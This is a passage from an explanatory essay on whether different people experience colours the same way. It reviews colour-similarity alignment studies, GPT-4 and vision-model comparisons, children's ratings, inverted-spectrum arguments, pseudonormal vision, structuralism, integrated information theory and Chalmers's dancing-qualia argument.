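The gap between 91.4% and 51% also doesn't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The 91.4% comes from averages over all the typical participants, and the 51% comes from groups of 128, whose ratings were much noisier.

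Kawakita and colleagues mention the GPT-4 result in their 2025 paper as a warning that a matching structure isn't enough to show that language models are conscious or experience colours as people do. *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, an article on the IAI website, makes the same point.

GPT-4's ratings could match people's even if it experienced nothing, because it learned from human writing, including what people say about colours. Similarly, someone who had never tasted wine but had read thousands of wine reviews could tell you that a Merlot is more like a Cabernet than like a Riesling. We would expect GPT-4's ratings to resemble people's whether or not it experienced anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A version of GPT-4 that could process pictures gave similar results when the researchers showed it patches of colour, with a slightly lower matching rate.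 That version had also learned from people's writing, so its match is no better as evidence of experience.

### Different tests, different winners

More recent studies have compared people with computer vision models, which turn each picture into a list of numbers and treat pictures with similar lists as similar. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen such models with people's similarity judgments, using both correlation and unsupervised alignment. Their results suggested that CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, came closest to matching the fine details of the structure of people's judgments.

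Igali and Shamoi tested eleven models against another kind of human data and found that different models did best. They used a model of colour naming, based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to several categories, such as "red" and "dark red". Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, matched it most closely, with correlations of 0.67. The best of the other models reached 0.58. After the researchers removed what ordinary distances between colours could explain, the gap widened, with correlations of about 0.47 and 0.28.

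When the researchers checked only whether each model grouped colours into the same main categories as people, the eleven models did about equally well. The results also depended on how the colours were shown. One CLIP model scored 0.40 with flat patches and 0.56 with shaded spheres. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different sets of models, but they show that which system seems most like us can depend on which aspect is compared.

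Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, compared 31 vision models with brain scans of 20 people looking at nine colours. In one condition people only looked, and in the other they also judged how similar the colours were. Xu reports that 28 of the models matched the brain better when people only looked. But the average correlations were 0.020 for looking only and −0.010 for judging, so on average the models hardly matched the brain in either condition. Models and brains might organise colours differently, or the scans might have been too noisy for any model to do well.

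### Children and colour words

The GPT-4 result also raises a doubt about the human results. If a model can learn from text which colours are similar, people may have learned some of this from language too. Their ratings could agree because they speak the same language rather than because colours look the same to them. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings may reflect concepts as well as experience.

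Language might also change the experience itself. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, suggest that sharing a language may make people's similarity structures more alike. They cite a study in which Russian speakers, whose language has separate basic words for light and dark blue, distinguished those shades faster than English speakers did. But if language affects only how people rate similarity, agreement between their ratings is as misleading as agreement about colour names.

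Young children are a useful test because their use of colour words is still changing. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* describes a study led by Yusuke Moriguchi that included Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. They rated the similarity of nine colours on a four-point scale. The children's patterns of similarity were very similar to the adults' at every age and in both countries, although ratings of some pairs became slightly more adult-like with age. Moriguchi said this consistency was surprising because children's understanding of colour names changes so much over these years.

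This is some evidence that colour words aren't the main source of the structure, but it isn't conclusive. Many three-year-olds already know a few colour words, and nine colours can show only the structure's broad outline.

Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argued that even the small changes with age might not be real. They imitated children by making the ratings of randomly chosen adults noisier. They replaced 20% of the ratings with random ones for a three-year-old and 5% for a twelve-year-old, and added some variation to each rating. The altered ratings showed the same changes with age as real children's ratings.

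This happens because random answers move averages towards the middle of the scale. Suppose adults always give a pair of colours a 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random answers average 2.5, so if a fifth of a child's answers are random, her average will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. If only 5% are random, it will be about 1.08. The pair will seem to become more similar as children get older, even if the two colours look equally similar at every age.

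If Bosten and Franklin are right, the study gives no reason to think that colours are related differently for children than for adults. But they also doubt that it tells us anything specific about experience. Models of the basic colour signals from the eye can explain similarity ratings well, and processing at many later stages can affect the ratings. So two people's ratings might agree because their eyes are alike, even if later processing in their brains differs.

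### From groups to individuals

All the alignments by Kawakita and colleagues compared groups, and Oizumi told the University of Tokyo that they "could not say anything about individual differences". An average can hide these differences completely. Suppose half of all people find orange closer to red and the other half find it closer to yellow. Two large random groups will each be split about evenly, so their averages will agree even though many pairs of people disagree.

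Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning one person's structure would take more than 4,000 ratings, almost as many as there are pairs of colours. In their experiment, 344 trials took about 40 minutes, so 4,000 would take nearly eight hours. Participants also used their own screens, which may have shown the colours slightly differently. Such differences matter little for large groups, but Ana and Ben would need to use the same screen.

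Researchers can study individuals with fewer judgments if they assume that a person's colours fit into a space with few dimensions. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) asked people to compare 58 colours three at a time. They used each person's answers to place the colours in a separate three-dimensional space for that person. This method uses no numerical scale, so differences between people can't come from how they use the numbers.

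The researchers tested each space by using it to predict judgments they had left out when building it. A person's own space predicted these significantly better than other people's spaces did, and better than LAB. So people differ reliably in how they judge colours to be related, and averaging over 128 people would have hidden these differences. The spaces also fell into two types, one with more distinct colour categories and another in which colours changed more continuously.

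These differences may be small, but they are a reason not to apply the group results to any two individuals. Zimnicki and Rogers also kept the colour labels when they used one person's space to predict another's judgments. They could therefore show that two people's judgments differed, but not whether the relations themselves differed or the same relations were attached to different colours.

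## Whether a complete match would settle the question

Suppose Ana and Ben each spend eight hours at the same screen rating colours, and the computer then aligns their two structures perfectly, pairing each of the 93 colours with itself. No other pairing fits as well. Ana and Ben also agree about which colours are warm, which are soothing, and whatever else we think to ask about. Could a tomato still look to Ben the way grass looks to Ana?

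### Locke's violets and marigolds

In 1689, John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could tell the flowers apart, so Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1982 that such a case is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out this kind of argument in four steps, starting from an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's:

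1. A man could wake up to find that red things look blue and blue things look red. He would tell us how cold the glowing coals looked.
2. He could then relearn the colour words, so that he called coals "red" again while remembering that they used to look different.
3. He could then lose those memories. He would now behave as if he had lost his memory and nothing else had happened to him.
4. If someone can be in this condition for part of his life, someone else could be in it from birth, and nothing he said or did would reveal it.

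Daniel Dennett and others have questioned the second and third steps. If everything seems normal to the man once he has lost his memories, his experiences may have swapped back while he was adapting. Even before he loses those memories, if he applies colour words effortlessly and only seems to remember that coals once looked blue, his memory may be wrong.

Ned Block tried to avoid these doubts with a story in which the person's brain stays the same. Someone fits your eyes with lenses that invert colours and takes you to a planet where the sky is yellow and grass is red. The lenses cancel the difference, so the sky looks blue to you, and the locals call it "blue". You agree with them about every colour name, although the sky presumably looks yellow to them. Block left black and white out of the swap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, shadows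 between pieces of fruit would still be dark there and highlights would still be bright, so you would notice if the lenses also swapped black and white.

These stories don't tell us whether human colours could be swapped without anyone noticing. For that we need a structural version of the argument:

1. Some rearrangement of human colour experiences leaves all the relations among them unchanged.
2. Someone could have the rearranged experiences from birth.
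3. What we can observe of a person's colour experiences depends only on those relations and on which objects cause which experiences.
4. So two people could match in everything observable and still have different colour experiences.

The first premise is that colour experience has a symmetry. If D is the table of differences and φ(i) is the colour that replaces colour i, then D(φ(i), φ(j)) must equal D(i, j) for every pair. Two corners of a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 3 can be swapped this way, but no corners of a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 4 can. Without a symmetry, a swap would change some of Ben's ratings.

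### Why human colours are hard to swap

Suppose Ben's experiences of red and green are swapped, and so are his experiences of blue and yellow. Ana would find out as soon as they discussed lightness. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so Ben would say that the most vivid things he calls "blue" are lighter than the most vivid things he calls "yellow".

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid this problem. One exchanges only red and green. Another exchanges blue with yellow and also black with white, so that light, vivid yellows change places with dark, vivid blues. The third combines the first two.

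Other irregularities make even these swaps detectable. The Munsell system, a standard way of ordering colours, places red, yellow, green, blue and purple at equal steps around a circle. Red and green are each one step from yellow, but blue is one step from green and two from red, because people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between blue and green. If Ben's red and green were swapped, he would distinguish fewer hues than Ana does between blue and the things they both call "red".

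The philosopher C. L. Hardin pointed out other asymmetries. Dark yellow looks brown, but dark blue and light blue both still look blue. Pale red has its own name, pink, but pale green does not. Red seems warm and blue seems cool, perhaps not just because we associate them with fire and water. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a commentary on Palmer's work, argues that the nature of colour experience depends partly on relations like this last one, between colours and things other than colours. Each relation we add to the comparison gives us another chance to detect a swap.

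The evidence isn't conclusive. For example, having a word for pink may be an accident of language. But the first premise of the structural argument is probably false for people with typical colour vision. If so, Ben's perfect match with Ana is good evidence against any of Palmer's swaps.

### Colours that nobody here has seen

Shoemaker replied that it doesn't matter if human colour experience is asymmetrical, as long as some possible creature's isn't. Black-and-white films give us a rough idea of what it would be like to see only in shades of grey. He thought someone who saw that way could have light and dark swapped. Block imagined people much like us who found it as natural to name light green as to name light red.

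David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argued, on the contrary, that every possible space of such qualities must be asymmetrical. That is a very strong claim, since it covers possible creatures as well as actual ones. But Shoemaker's greys are less symmetrical than they seem, because light and dark are also connected differently to shadows, lamps and sleep.

Functionalism would be false if even one possible creature's colours could be swapped without changing their causes and effects. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that functionalists therefore can't rely on Palmer's constraints, which come from the way human visual systems happen to work. The objection seems sound against a theory about all possible minds, but Ana and Ben both have human visual systems, so we can use facts about those systems as evidence.

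*The scrambling theorem* (2006) claims to prove that any one-to-one scrambling of colours is logically possible, whether or not colour space has a symmetry. This might be so if the relations between colours are scrambled too. Suppose tomatoes look to Ben the way grass looks to Ana, but this experience does everything in his mind that her experience of tomatoes does in hers. He judges it to be close to pink, finds it warm and stops at traffic lights when he has it, so he will never say anything that reveals the difference.

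But green doesn't look close to pink. If similarity is part of how colours look, Ben is wrong about his own experience every time he compares two colours. This hypothesis may be logically possible, but it is much stranger than Locke's, in which both men describe their experiences correctly.

On a less strange rival view, which also needs no symmetry, Ben has a set of colours that Ana has never experienced, related to one another exactly as hers are. Ayer's man, whose "red" might be unlike any colour Ayer had seen, could be such a person. The asymmetry of human colour space is no evidence against this view, because Ben's colours would be asymmetric in the same way. A swap needs symmetry only because it gives Ben the same colours as Ana in a different order.

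### Men whose pigments may be exchanged

A real group of people may have red and green swapped. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, starts from the standard explanation of red-green colour blindness. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cells, or cones, called R, G and B, and each type normally contains its own pigment. In a simple model, the brain receives two signals calculated from the average responses r, g and b of the three types:

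red–green signal = r − g

yellow–blue signal = g + r − b

A positive red–green signal makes things look reddish, and a negative one makes them look greenish. In one form of colour blindness, G-cones contain the R pigment. In another, R-cones contain the G pigment. Either way, r equals g, so the first signal is always zero and nothing looks reddish or greenish. Different genes cause the two conditions, and a man who had both would have the pigments exchanged. With made-up responses to a tomato, the model gives these results:

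| Pigments | r | g | b | Red–green signal | Yellow–blue signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| R pigment in both R- and G-cones | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Exchanged | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The man in the last row should see the tomato as green. He would have learned to call it "red", and he would pass ordinary colour vision tests because he can distinguish the same lights as anyone else. Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate that about 14 men in 10,000 have exchanged pigments like his. If half of the 426 typical viewers in the experiment with 93 colours were men, we would expect about 0.3 such men among them, so the group results could hardly have revealed the exchange.

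Nida-Rümelin argues that a philosophical theory is in trouble if it implies that a hypothesis vision scientists take seriously is incoherent. She doesn't claim that such men certainly exist. Ross objects to this use of the science in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* (1999). He says her case depends on vision scientists describing these men as having inverted colours. A scientist's description of how things look to someone may include assumptions that the measurements don't support.

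One might also object that a cone with the R pigment is an R-cone wherever it is, so the men have normal vision by definition. Nida-Rümelin answers that exchanging the pigments leaves the rest of the nervous system unchanged. If the definition were right, the same brain state would produce an experience of red in one man and of green in another only because different lights had caused it, and the brain has no access to that difference.

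Her answer assumes that R-cones and G-cones differ in something besides their pigments, such as how they connect to the brain. So far, researchers have found almost no such difference. If the brain has to learn from the signals which cones are which, swapping the pigments from birth might not change how tomatoes look.

Asymmetries in colour space might reveal whether a man's red and green pigments have been exchanged. Suppose people distinguish more hues between blue and red than between blue and green because of processing that comes after the red–green signal. A man with exchanged pigments would then distinguish more hues than other people do between blue and what he calls "green", and fewer between blue and what he calls "red". If the asymmetry comes from the pigments themselves, his results would be normal, and we would have to examine his genes or retina to detect the exchange. Even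 then, we would need a theory of the later processing to tell whether his experiences were swapped too.

### How noise hides an asymmetry

An asymmetry can reveal a swap only if it is large enough to measure. Suppose Ana rates the difference between blue and red at 5 on average and the difference between blue and green at 4.8. If Ben's red and green are swapped and he is otherwise like her, his average for blue and red will be 4.8. Their averages for blue and red will differ by 0.2, while each person's ratings vary between trials with a standard deviation of 1.5.

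We want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If each of them rates the pair n times, we can calculate n like this:

1. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 1.5 × √(2/n).
2. A 5% test calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
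3. So 0.2 = 2.80 × 1.5 × √(2/n).
4. Squaring and rearranging gives n = 2 × 1.5² × 2.80² / 0.2², which is about 880.

Each of them would have to rate the same two colours about 880 times. At the pace of the online experiment, that would take about an hour and three-quarters, and they would probably start repeating earlier answers from memory. With 20 ratings each, the test would detect the difference about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it gives a false alarm.

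The number of ratings depends on the square of the difference:

| True difference between the averages | Ratings needed from each person |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 35 |
| 0.5 | about 140 |
| 0.2 | about 880 |
| 0.1 | about 3,500 |

Comparing many pairs helps because a swap would change many ratings at once, in directions we can predict. If 44 pairs each differed by 0.2, about 20 ratings of each pair would be enough, provided the errors were independent.

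But Zimnicki and Rogers found that people with ordinary colour vision also differ from one another. If typical viewers' average ratings of blue and red often differ by 0.3, then a difference of 0.2 between Ana and Ben is no reason to suspect a swap, however precisely we measure it. To suspect one, we would need to see the whole pattern that the swap predicts.

### What a bare structure says

Suppose we measure everything perfectly and find that Ben's structure is identical to Ana's. How much we learn from this depends on what we already know about the relations in that structure.

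In 1927 Bertrand Russell suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like in themselves. The following year the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge. Given enough objects, we can always define relations among them that have any structure we like. So if we know only that some relations with a certain structure exist, we know only how many objects there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter. The same objection applies to Rudolf Carnap's 1928 book, which tried to describe everything science knows in purely structural terms.

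For example, three of Ana's colours differ from one another by 2, 3 and 4. We can assign the same numbers to pairs of everyday objects: 2 to a fork and an umbrella, 3 to the umbrella and a bicycle, and 4 to the fork and the bicycle. The three objects then have the same structure as Ana's colours. So if we say only that Ben's mind contains three things with some relations of this form, our claim will be true of anyone whose mind contains three things.

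The claim becomes informative once we specify the relations. If 2, 3 and 4 measure how different the colours look to Ben, the claim could easily have been false. Colour researchers specify the relations before seeing the results, so Newman's objection doesn't make their findings trivial. Paßler and Doerig deal with a similar problem about the brain. They cite Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The likeness means nothing because Churchill's face had no effect on the trail. Paßler and Doerig's requirement that the brain use the mirrored relations is meant to exclude such accidents.

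But to specify the relation in Ben's case, we have to assume that looking similar is the same relation for him as for Ana. We can't check this assumption by comparing the structures, because we need it to interpret them. It is weaker than the assumption that red looks the same to both of them, but we are still assuming that their experiences have something in common.

The philosopher Keith Allen criticises the colour studies on different grounds in *Is your red my red?*. He was responding to the experiment with 93 colours and to a *New Scientist* report that called it the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. Allen argues that colours are so closely related that a difference in one affects the rest. If Ana's red differs from Ben's, all their other colours differ too, but the overall structure of their colour experiences can still be the same.

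A map shows how two systems could match on every comparison and still differ. Moving one town changes its distances to all the others, which would show up on a mileage chart, but moving every town ten miles east leaves the chart unchanged. The colour experiment was a good test for differences that change how colours relate to each other, such as those between typical and colour-blind viewers. It couldn't detect a difference that leaves those relations unchanged, even with ten times as many colours.

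### What could be left over

Some philosophers and scientists think no difference in experience could remain after a complete match. They include neurophenomenal structuralists such as Holger Lyre, who hold that an experience of blue consists in its relations to other experiences. If they are right, comparing colours to towns on a map is misleading, because towns have a location on the Earth as well as distances from one another, while colours would have only the distances.

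Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the researchers behind the colour studies, supports this kind of view with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lemma shows an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine it "up to isomorphism", meaning that these relations can't distinguish it from an object with an equivalent structure. But the lemma leaves open whether experiences have any features besides their relations. It also applies only to objects in a single category. If Ana's experiences form one category and Ben's another, we would need relations between her experiences and his to put them in the same one, and nobody can observe those relations.

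An externalist can reach the same conclusion without structuralism. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) argues that Palmer's undetectable changes are possible only if experience depends entirely on what is inside a person. If how a tomato looks depends partly on its own colour, Ana and Ben may have the same experience because they both see that colour. An externalist could say that a man with exchanged pigments sees tomatoes as red, but would then have to accept that the same brain state can go with different experiences, which Nida-Rümelin found mysterious.

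Others think the question makes no sense. Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, distinguished the form of experience from its content. Chalmers, whom Kleiner quotes, summarizes the distinction by saying that we can easily communicate the form but not the content. Schlick thought a claim was meaningless if nobody could ever verify it, and the inverted spectrum was one of his examples. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Frege–Schlick view, we can sensibly ask whether tomatoes look to you as they did yesterday, but not whether they look to you as they do to me.

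Wittgenstein compared the problem to a group of people who each have a box and call whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. Each box might contain something different, or nothing, and the word would still be useful, so its use can't depend on what is in the boxes. He also compared "he has the same thing that I have" to "it's five o'clock on the sun". We tell the time of day by where the sun is in the sky, and nobody has said what would count as five o'clock on the sun itself. It doesn't help to explain that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here.

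These examples show that sharing a word doesn't guarantee sharing an experience, and that we need to explain what "the same" means when we apply it to two people. They don't show that no explanation is possible. Wittgenstein himself allowed that a man could say his colours had changed overnight. If one person's experiences can differ in this way from one day to the next, it is hard to see why two people's experiences couldn't. A defender of Schlick will answer that memory connects the man's experiences, while nothing connects those of different people. But memory seems to be how the man finds out about the difference, and we would need a further argument to show that there is no difference without it.

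A third group thinks that each experience has its own character, which could differ between two people whose relations all match. Le states this view clearly in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, as the starting point for a speculative theory. We can measure how similar two blues look, but labeling one 7 and the other 31 doesn't describe how either one looks. Le adds that the state of a person's brain might still determine exactly how blue looks to them, even if no description could convey it. In that case, sufficiently similar brains would be evidence that two people see the same blue.

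Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies an experience with a particular structure of causes and effects within a system, combines parts of the first and third views. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, hold that an experience is what it is "in an *absolute* sense, not relative to something else". They agree with the structuralists that all quality is structure, but they mean the structure inside each experience. On their view, red resembles orange because of how each experience is structured. They therefore agree with the colour researchers that matching relations are necessary for two systems to have the same experiences but don't establish that the experiences are the same.

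If IIT is right, we could in principle compare Ana's red with Ben's by calculating the causal structure in each brain. Nobody can do that yet. Hendren and colleagues call the structure meant to correspond to a colour "just a placeholder for now", because red seems to have no parts we could describe by attending to it. They propose using measured similarities between colours to help find it. This is a reasonable start, but a structure chosen because it reproduces the similarities can't be independent evidence about what the similarities leave out.

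### Replacing a brain piece by piece

David Chalmers thinks that experiences do have a character beyond their relations, and that inverted colours are logically possible. He has nevertheless argued that, given the laws of our world, two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences. If he is right, a match of that kind would be enough. The argument, which he published in the 1990s, goes like this:

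1. Suppose that a silicon copy of Ana's brain, in which a chip does the work of each neuron, would see blue where she sees red.
2. We could turn her brain into the copy gradually, in ten stages that each replace a tenth of her neurons. The change from red to blue has to happen somewhere along the way, so at least one stage must account for a tenth of it or more.
3. At that stage, we install the chips next to the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two. When we flip the switch, Ana's experience of the tomato in front of her changes noticeably. When we flip it back, her experience changes back.
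4. The chips send the same signals as the neurons, so the rest of her brain works as before. She goes on saying that the tomato looks the same, and she forms no belief that anything has changed.
5. It is very implausible that a rational, attentive person's colours could dance back and forth in front of her without her noticing. So the copy would see red.

Ana would say that nothing had changed whether or not it had, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to this argument. Gamez thinks we couldn't trust the reports of someone with a chip in her brain for the same reason. The argument rests entirely on how implausible it is that Ana could be so wrong.

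The main objection is that this begs the question. If "noticing" means forming a belief and being ready to report it, Chalmers has stipulated that Ana can't notice, because he keeps all the signals that produce her beliefs and reports the same. Someone who thinks that experience depends on what a brain is made of, or on its internal causes and effects, already accepts that a person's beliefs could fail to match her experience in such a case. Grasso and colleagues predict something similar based on IIT, which implies that changing the causal structure of the relevant part of the brain should change the experience, even if activity and behaviour stay much the same.

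Chalmers can reply that in every case we know of, people who are attentive and thinking clearly notice large changes in what they experience. But all those cases involve ordinary brains, in which a change of experience comes with a change in the signals, so we can't learn from them what would happen if we kept the signals fixed and changed only what carried them.

The argument gives us some reason to doubt that functional duplicates could have different experiences. The strength of that reason depends on how likely we thought it was that someone could be completely wrong about what she was seeing. When two rival hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the evidence can't change the odds between them, so only considerations like this one can.

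Ana and Ben aren't functional duplicates. Chalmers's principle applies to systems organised alike down to the interactions between individual neurons, while colour ratings compare only people's final judgements. Two people could agree in every rating and still differ at the neural level. A man with exchanged pigments differs from most people at that level, since the same tomato sends a different signal down his red–green channel. So Chalmers could accept that this man sees green where others see red, even if his ratings matched theirs exactly.
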